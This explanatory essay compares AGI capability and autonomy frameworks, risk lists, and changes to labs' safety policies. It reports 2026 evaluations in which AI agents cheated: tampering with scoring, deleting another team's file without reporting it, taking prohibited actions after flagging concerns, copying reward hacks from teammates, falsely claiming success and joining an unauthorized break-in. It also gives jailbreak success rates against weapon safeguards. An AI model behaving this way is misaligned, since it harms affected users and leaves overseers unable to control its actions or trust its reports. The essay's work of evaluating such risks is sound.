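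Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated the lab's research from end to end, and that people remain involved even where AI has automated some parts. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Gemini's development, has since described a more independent arrangement in which agents now control part of the lab's computing budget and decide which experiments to run for the next Gemini model (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*).

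An agent that decides what to try and how to spend resources is closer to Level 5 autonomy than one that completes an assigned task. But people can still see these agents' reasoning. DeepMind also hasn't disclosed how much computing power the agents control or which experiments they choose, so their work could be a large share of the research or a small trial.

#### Whole projects

A two-hour task is a small part of a research project, so success at the task doesn't show that an agent could run the project. Owen and Bye (2026) tested a whole project in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. They asked recent models to invent an AI training technique that would match one human researchers had described in a recent paper, which the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran their own experiments, using thousands of dollars' worth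 of computing time, but their best attempt achieved only 15% of the improvement that the human technique did.

These are early results based on a single technique, and matching a published success is a high standard, since most human projects don't produce one. But the results fit the other evidence. Agents can work alone on many tasks that last a few hours, but people still do much of the work of choosing those tasks and turning the results into something new.

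#### Whether these agents are at Level 5

The table defines Level 5, an Agent, only as "fully autonomous AI". In the text, Morris and colleagues add that an Agent must be able to act in an aligned way, meaning as people intend, without continuous oversight, and must know when to consult them.

Completion rates don't test this condition. OpenAI's 46% leaves 54% of tasks unfinished or needing help, and the condition depends on what the agents did in those cases. An agent that recognized every failure and asked for help would be closer to Level 5 than one that finished 90% of its tasks and falsely reported success on the rest. Owen and Bye give a reason for doubt in their subtitle, which answers whether AI can automate AI research with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". In the incidents of 2026, some agents broke into other organizations' computers, which is evidence against agents meeting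 the requirement to act as people intend.

Today's agents as a class are not at Level 5. In most research and programming they are at Level 4 or below, because people choose the tasks, answer questions and check results. Some people leave agents unattended, and an agent may work entirely on its own during a short task. That is full autonomy in practice, but it meets the framework's condition for Level 5 only if the agent can be trusted to behave well and to ask when it should.

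The prediction for Level 5 therefore still holds, but mainly because of how Morris and colleagues define the level. Any number of companies could use unsupervised agents without disproving it, as long as the agents sometimes misbehaved. If Level 5 meant only that agents worked unsupervised, the prediction would already be wrong.

The prediction for Level 4 was less accurate. The table has AI leading the work once it reaches Expert AGI. Nobody has shown that current models perform at that level on most tasks, yet they already lead a good deal of programming. The paper's point about uneven abilities explains why, since a model can be much better at programming than its overall level suggests. But this unevenness also makes the predictions for general systems less useful, because a system's overall level is a poor guide to which jobs it is ready to lead.

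High performance alone also isn't enough to unlock Level 5 autonomy. Knowing when to ask for help is a metacognitive task, so an Exceptional AGI would probably do it well. But a system could outperform 99% of skilled adults at nearly everything and still pursue a goal people didn't intend. A less capable system that reliably stopped when unsure might be safer to leave unsupervised on a small job. The unlocking column would be more convincing if it listed evidence of alignment next to the performance levels.

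### Measuring autonomy without assuming alignment

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who also grade systems by generality, offer the main alternative. They define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. Their six grades of autonomy, adapted from the levels for self-driving cars, describe how much a system does without its "principal", usually the person or group it works for.

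| Grade of autonomy | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A.0 None | only what the principal dictates | |
| A.1 Restricted | one automated task, with the principal directly overseeing everything else | |
| A.2 Partial | a range of tasks, while the principal stays engaged and ready to take over | ChatGPT-3.5 |
| A.3 Intermediate | most tasks, with the principal's input on critical decisions | AlphaGo; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
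| A.4 High | all tasks in certain circumstances, with the principal's oversight outside them | Waymo's self-driving car |
| A.5 Full | all tasks, without oversight or control | |

The clearest difference from the DeepMind table is at the highest level. A system that does everything unsupervised is at A.5 whether it behaves well or badly, while a misaligned system that nobody supervises has no obvious level under the DeepMind definition. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue separately that full autonomy is undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained, it is robustly aligned and its capabilities are significantly limited. Separating the classification from the judgment is more convenient for a regulator, who can say that a system is fully autonomous and also that it shouldn't be.

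They also separate autonomy from "efficacy", the effect a system can have on its surroundings. AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy, but AlphaGo can only place stones on a board, while Claude can operate a computer. The efficacy grade depends on how much a system can change and where it acts. A system with a minor impact gets E.1 in a simulation, E.2 if it affects the world only through people and E.3 if it acts directly on physical things. Each step up in impact adds one grade, to a maximum of E.5. A system that only observes gets E.0 in any of these settings.

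Efficacy covers how directly a system can act on the world, which an autonomy level leaves out. An unattended model that recommends share trades and one that executes them may need equally little help from people, but only the second can lose millions by itself. The three environments fit software badly, because an agent that transfers money or deletes a database acts without a person in between but touches nothing physical. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate Claude E.3 because it can act on the world more directly through other programs, and they say the scheme needs refinement.

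Kasirzadeh and Gabriel take a stricter view of oversight than Shneiderman. They write that a system can gain autonomy only if the principal directs or oversees it less often or less strongly. This is true of moment-to-moment direction, since an agent can't work alone if a programmer approves every line. But people can keep other kinds of control, such as limiting what the agent can access or reversing its actions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel themselves recommend continuous monitoring of highly autonomous agents and a way to override them, while periodic review may be enough for agents at A.1.

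The DeepMind levels better describe how a person experiences the work. The grades from A.0 to A.5 don't distinguish a model that answers when asked from one that helps choose the goal, so a designer planning how people will use a product learns more from the DeepMind levels "Consultant" and "Collaborator". Autonomy and efficacy together are more useful for deciding how closely to supervise a system.

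### Two meanings of "Expert"

Autonomy Level 4 is called "AI as an Expert", but on the performance scale Expert is Level 3 and Level 4 is Exceptional. Describing a model as "Expert, Level 4" could therefore mean either that it leads the work or that it outperforms 99% of skilled adults.

A system can easily be an Expert in one sense and not the other. A model with Expert performance may serve as a Tool that only corrects spelling, and an overconfident company could let an Emerging model lead a project. "Expert" is also a strange name for the party that leads, since human experts often work as consultants (Level 2 in the table), giving advice when asked and leaving the decision to the client.

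"AI-led" would be a clearer name for autonomy Level 4. Anyone who keeps the original name should write "autonomy Level 4" in full and give the performance level separately, for example "Competent at programming, used at autonomy Level 4 for changes to the library's website".

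## Judging the risks at each level

Morris and colleagues list the risks of AI systems in two ways, by performance level and by autonomy level. They regard both lists as outlines and want researchers to work out a fuller risk profile for each level.

### Two routes from a rating to a risk

The main dangers change as systems become more capable. Morris and colleagues expect most harm from narrow systems, and from general systems at the Emerging and Competent levels, to come from people misusing them, deliberately or by accident. These general systems also get many tasks wrong. Expert AGI makes fewer mistakes, but AI can replace human labor in more industries, so job losses and economic disruption become likely. Exceptional AGI and ASI bring extreme risks, up to human extinction. A system that outperforms its operators on a broad range of tasks might deceive them to reach a goal they specified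 badly.

The risks also depend on how fast AI moves up the levels. If it advances faster than regulation and diplomacy can adapt, the first country to build an ASI might gain a large military advantage. The order in which a system acquires its skills matters too. Morris and colleagues give the example of a system that becomes strong at chemical engineering before ethical reasoning.

The autonomy route uses the second table, which lists examples of the risks that each autonomy level introduces. Here they are beside the systems likely to make each level work, and the risks that the capability route predicts for those systems:

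| Autonomy level | Likely with | Risks listed for this autonomy level | Risks expected from these systems' capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool | Competent narrow | loss of skills, for instance through over-reliance; disruption of established industries | misuse |
| 2. Consultant | Expert narrow; Emerging general | over-trust; radicalization; targeted manipulation | misuse and errors |
| 3. Collaborator | Expert narrow; Competent general | treating AI as human, including one-sided emotional attachment; rapid societal change | misuse and errors |
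| 4. Expert | Expert general | mass labor displacement; widespread listlessness; a declining belief that humans are exceptional | job losses and economic disruption |
| 5. Agent | Exceptional general; ASI | misalignment; concentration of power | extreme risks, such as deception of operators |

The routes agree closely in the last two rows, but the same researchers decided which performance level makes each autonomy level likely, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. The routes agree less at the Tool level, where the table already lists the disruption of industries. Both could be right if a narrow tool disrupts one industry and Expert AGI disrupts many at once.

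### One model at a bank

Suppose a bank uses a Competent general model to help with customers' calls. If the bank judges risk by the model's capability, it should worry about errors, such as a wrong mortgage rate, and about misuse, such as a caller who tricks the model into revealing someone else's balance. Job losses and deception should become concerns only with more capable models.

According to the autonomy route, the risks depend on how the bank uses the model:

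- As a Tool, it looks up the bank's rules for employees, who gradually forget them.
- As a Consultant, it drafts an answer on request, and a busy employee may read out a wrong one without checking.
- As a Collaborator, it works through complaints with an employee, who may come to think of it as a friend.
- At autonomy Level 4, it leads the calls while employees only approve refunds, so the bank needs fewer of them.
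- As an Agent with a target for closing complaints, it may close them without solving the problem.

Neither a better model nor human checking is enough alone. Suppose the bank gets 10,000 calls a day and the model gives a wrong answer in 2% of them, or 200 calls. If employees catch three-quarters of the errors, 50 wrong answers reach customers. If the bank then buys a better model that is wrong in only 0.5% of calls but removes the checks, 50 wrong answers still reach customers.

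### Arguments and lists

Morris and colleagues argue that Expert AGI threatens jobs because it is good enough to replace workers in many industries, and that Exceptional AGI might deceive its operators because it is better than they are at so many things. The argument about jobs is convincing, at least for non-physical work. The argument about deception is weaker, because deceiving someone doesn't require being better than them at most tasks. A student can fool a professor about having read a book, and a fairly weak system might likewise mislead a programmer about whether it ran a test.

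Morris and colleagues list risks for each level of autonomy, mostly without arguing for them. Radicalization may appear at the Consultant level because recommender systems are among the examples of Consultants. Agents could concentrate power because a ruler or company with enough of them would need fewer people's cooperation. But Morris and colleagues don't make these arguments, so the list is more useful as a set of reminders than as a forecast.

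Listing misalignment as a Level 5 risk is also puzzling, since a misaligned system doesn't meet the framework's condition for being an Agent. The sensible interpretation is that people might give full autonomy to a system that isn't ready for it, which they could do at any performance level.

### Testing dangerous abilities

A benchmark could measure some risks directly by including tasks such as deceiving people, persuading them or doing advanced biochemistry. Morris and colleagues call this controversial but lean towards it, because most of these skills have good uses as well as bad ones. Testers can run the tasks in a sealed environment.

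The main objection to a public test is that bad actors could train a model on the dangerous tasks until it did well, and use published scores to choose which model to start with. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that malicious people might optimize for the test, and leave the problem to further research.

Keeping test tasks private prevents people from using them to train a dangerous model. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, has results from 17 benchmarks whose test items are private. Gray Swan's aim is to keep the items out of training data in general. However, outsiders can't judge whether private tasks are any good. An independent body could inspect the tasks and publish only the methods and results, although the results might still show bad actors which models are most useful to them.

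Two of these benchmarks measure whether a model's safeguards hold when someone tries to trick it into helping with a weapon. Gray Swan reports that a single attempt got past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. The rates for Google's Gemini 4 Neon were 5.7% and 6.2%. If attempts were independent, 24 attempts would have about an even chance of getting past Astra's biological safeguards at least once. But real attempts are not independent, and a company may block a user who keeps trying.

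Systems at the same performance level can pose different risks, because the level doesn't measure their safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. The public can use Fable, while only vetted people and organizations get direct access to Mythos. Giving everyone Mythos would be riskier, even though the underlying capability is the same.

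### What became of Anthropic's safety levels

Morris and colleagues suggested connecting their scale to the AI Safety Levels (ASLs) that Anthropic introduced in September 2023. Anthropic modeled these on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each ASL linked dangerous abilities to the precautions they required, and the best models of 2023 were at ASL-2. If an AGI benchmark included tasks matched to the ASLs, a rater could go straight from a test result to a set of precautions. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the precautions in place before reaching the next level.

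Anthropic has since abandoned much of this structure. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows how:

- In October 2024, the company stopped assigning ASLs to models and used the term only for groups of safeguards. Dangerous abilities got separate thresholds.
- In March 2025, it dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level one level ahead, because the thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".
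- In February 2026, it rewrote the whole policy.

Anthropic (2026) said it made the rewrite partly because preset capability levels had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In biology, for example, its models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials give better evidence, but they take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

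Version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December 2026, uses ASLs only to describe the safeguards on existing models. For future models, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that the risk is low, instead of following a fixed list of precautions. (Anthropic can still pause, and in November it paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported.)

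A rater can therefore no longer match the two scales level by level, but could still match tests to particular thresholds. The current policy has four:

- helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons;
- replacing the rare experts whom a team would need to develop new ones;
- being in a position to commit serious sabotage, through heavy use and access to sensitive assets;
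- automating or greatly speeding up research in important fields, including AI.

The sabotage threshold depends on how people use a system as well as what it can do. This supports Morris and colleagues' decision to consider autonomy alongside capability when judging risk.

In September 2026 Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had crossed the first weapons threshold but not the second. Fable 5.2, a later model, is only Emerging at a strict pass mark. Using a model to make a weapon is human misuse, the kind of risk expected at that level under the capability route. But such a weapon could cause a catastrophe, so the level is a better guide here to who would cause the harm than to how severe it could be.

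### Why DeepMind planned for Exceptional AGI

In April 2025, 30 researchers, including Legg and Dafoe, set out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing harm on a scale that affects humanity as a whole in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. The plan covers Exceptional AGI (Level 4). The researchers wanted to prepare before such harm occurred, but only for abilities whose development they could roughly foresee. They left the new risks of Superintelligence for later because it might have abilities that nobody can yet predict.

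They call the choice of level illustrative. They think no single level marks where the risks appear, because different harms require different abilities. This view is more cautious than the order of risks in the 2023 framework.

The plan rests on five assumptions:

- developers will keep using today's general approach, based on learning, more computing power and better algorithms;
- AI will not stop improving at the human level;
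- nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, but 2030 is plausible;
- AI may speed up AI research, which would produce better AI and speed up research further;
- abilities will not make large sudden jumps if computing power and research effort grow gradually.

These assumptions shape the plan. Because AI may surpass its supervisors, the researchers want it to help with supervision. For example, two copies of a model could point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. Because time may be short, they prefer methods that fit into current training. They also assume that AI won't improve in sudden jumps, which makes it reasonable to plan for Level 4 first. If a chatbot could become a superintelligence in one step, there would be no time to revise the plan.

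The researchers sort risks by cause and not by level:

| Risk | What causes the harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | a user who intends it | a hacker uses AI to attack critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | an AI system that knowingly acts against its developer's intentions | a model gives convincing answers that it knows are wrong |
| Mistakes | an AI system that doesn't realize the consequences | an agent overloads a power line that needs maintenance |
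| Structural risks | interactions among many people, organizations or systems | people gradually lose control to AI |

The plan focuses on misuse and misalignment. The researchers expect ordinary safety engineering to prevent most severe mistakes, and they think structural risks often need new norms or institutions. Job displacement is a structural risk, so the plan does not cover the main danger the 2023 framework associates with Expert AGI.

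Goal drift, the risk that a system might change its goals if it learns a great deal while in use, now deserves another look. The researchers postponed it partly because they expected AI to remain poor at this kind of learning for some time, and they cited the ARC puzzles as a test of it. GPT-6.2 Astra's high scores on ARC's puzzles and games weaken that reason for waiting, though they don't show that its goals drift. The researchers also asked developers to keep monitoring how well their systems learn while in use.

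### Cheating by agents in 2026

The best public models of December 2026 are Emerging or Competent, depending on where the pass mark is set. If we judge risk by capability level, their main risks should be human misuse and error. But agents built on such models already do things even when the information available to them indicates that people don't want them done.

Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

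The rates below come from Gray Swan and, for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash, from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
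| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Astra and Fable are near the top of this table, but they would be near the bottom if cheating simply increased with capability. Differences in training probably matter more. A low rate can still produce many incidents, since an agent that cheated in 0.8% of a million tasks would cheat 8,000 times. But the 25 scenarios are not a random sample of real work, so these rates are not a sound basis for predicting the number of incidents in a company.

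Britain's AI Security Institute found that AI models cheated in cybersecurity tests, defining cheating as any action that broke the rules or went outside the permitted scope. It had not prompted any model to cheat. An automated monitor looked for violations and may have missed some, so the institute treats its figures as lower bounds. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out prohibited actions after flagging concerns about them. In the 2025 plan's terms, that looks like misalignment rather than a mistake. The Decoder also reports that the institute warned that more capable models could do greater harm even if they cheat no more often, because their methods may work better and be harder to detect.

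Cheating can also spread from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record.

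METR, an independent evaluator, found in August 2026 that OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had communicated without permission and joined in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rating one agent at a time would miss this kind of risk. The performance and autonomy levels don't describe how a group of agents behaves, although the structural risks in the 2025 plan include interactions among AI systems.

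Most reported misbehavior is much less serious. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports from users, which an AI classifier sorted by severity. About 79% describe negligible or minor harm, and 3.4% describe critical or irreversible harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people may be more likely to post about dramatic failures than dull ones. The companies do take the problem seriously. Anthropic, for example, raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

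### Testing the prediction about jobs

Call centers would be a good place to test the prediction about jobs, because much of the work is answering routine questions. A survey might find, for example, that call center employment had fallen by 10% since chatbots became common.

This would be weak evidence that AI had displaced workers, because companies also cut jobs for other reasons. Comparing companies that use chatbots with similar companies that don't would be more informative. Even if AI caused the whole decline, a 10% drop in one occupation would be far from the mass displacement that Morris and colleagues list as a risk at autonomy Level 4. But it would mean AI had begun to displace workers before any general system had clearly reached the Expert level.

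### Did the risks come early?

Among the risks tied to capability, misalignment seems to have appeared earlier than the framework predicted, and job losses might too. This may be because general systems, as the framework describes them, have uneven abilities, and people can give a system more autonomy on the tasks it does best.

This would explain early job losses well. An employer who wants to replace call center workers needs a model that is good at calls, and doesn't care whether it can learn an unfamiliar game. A model could be rated Expert at answering routine questions but Emerging overall. The employer might even accept worse service if the model were cheap enough.

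Early autonomy explains only part of the misalignment. The autonomy table lists misalignment as a risk at the Agent level, and people now leave agents to work unattended, so in that respect the risk has appeared roughly where the table places it. Autonomy also helps explain the damage, since an agent can't delete another team's file unless someone lets it. But autonomy doesn't explain why a model breaks a rule it has recognized. The same model used as a Consultant might still give a misleading answer, though a person would have a better chance of catching it.

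Morris and colleagues wrote that extreme risks are most likely to emerge at Exceptional AGI and above. The evidence doesn't refute this, because the incidents of 2026, though serious, did not threaten humanity's survival. It does count against the idea that misaligned behavior begins at that level.

If people can use uneven ability to explain every risk that arrives early, the overall level predicts very little. A rater can test the explanation by measuring the system on the relevant task beforehand and predicting the risk from that result. The bank, for example, could estimate how many jobs are at stake by comparing the model with its own employees on real calls. To assess misalignment, it would need to run a separate trial in which the model could meet its target by closing complaints unsolved, and check how often it did.
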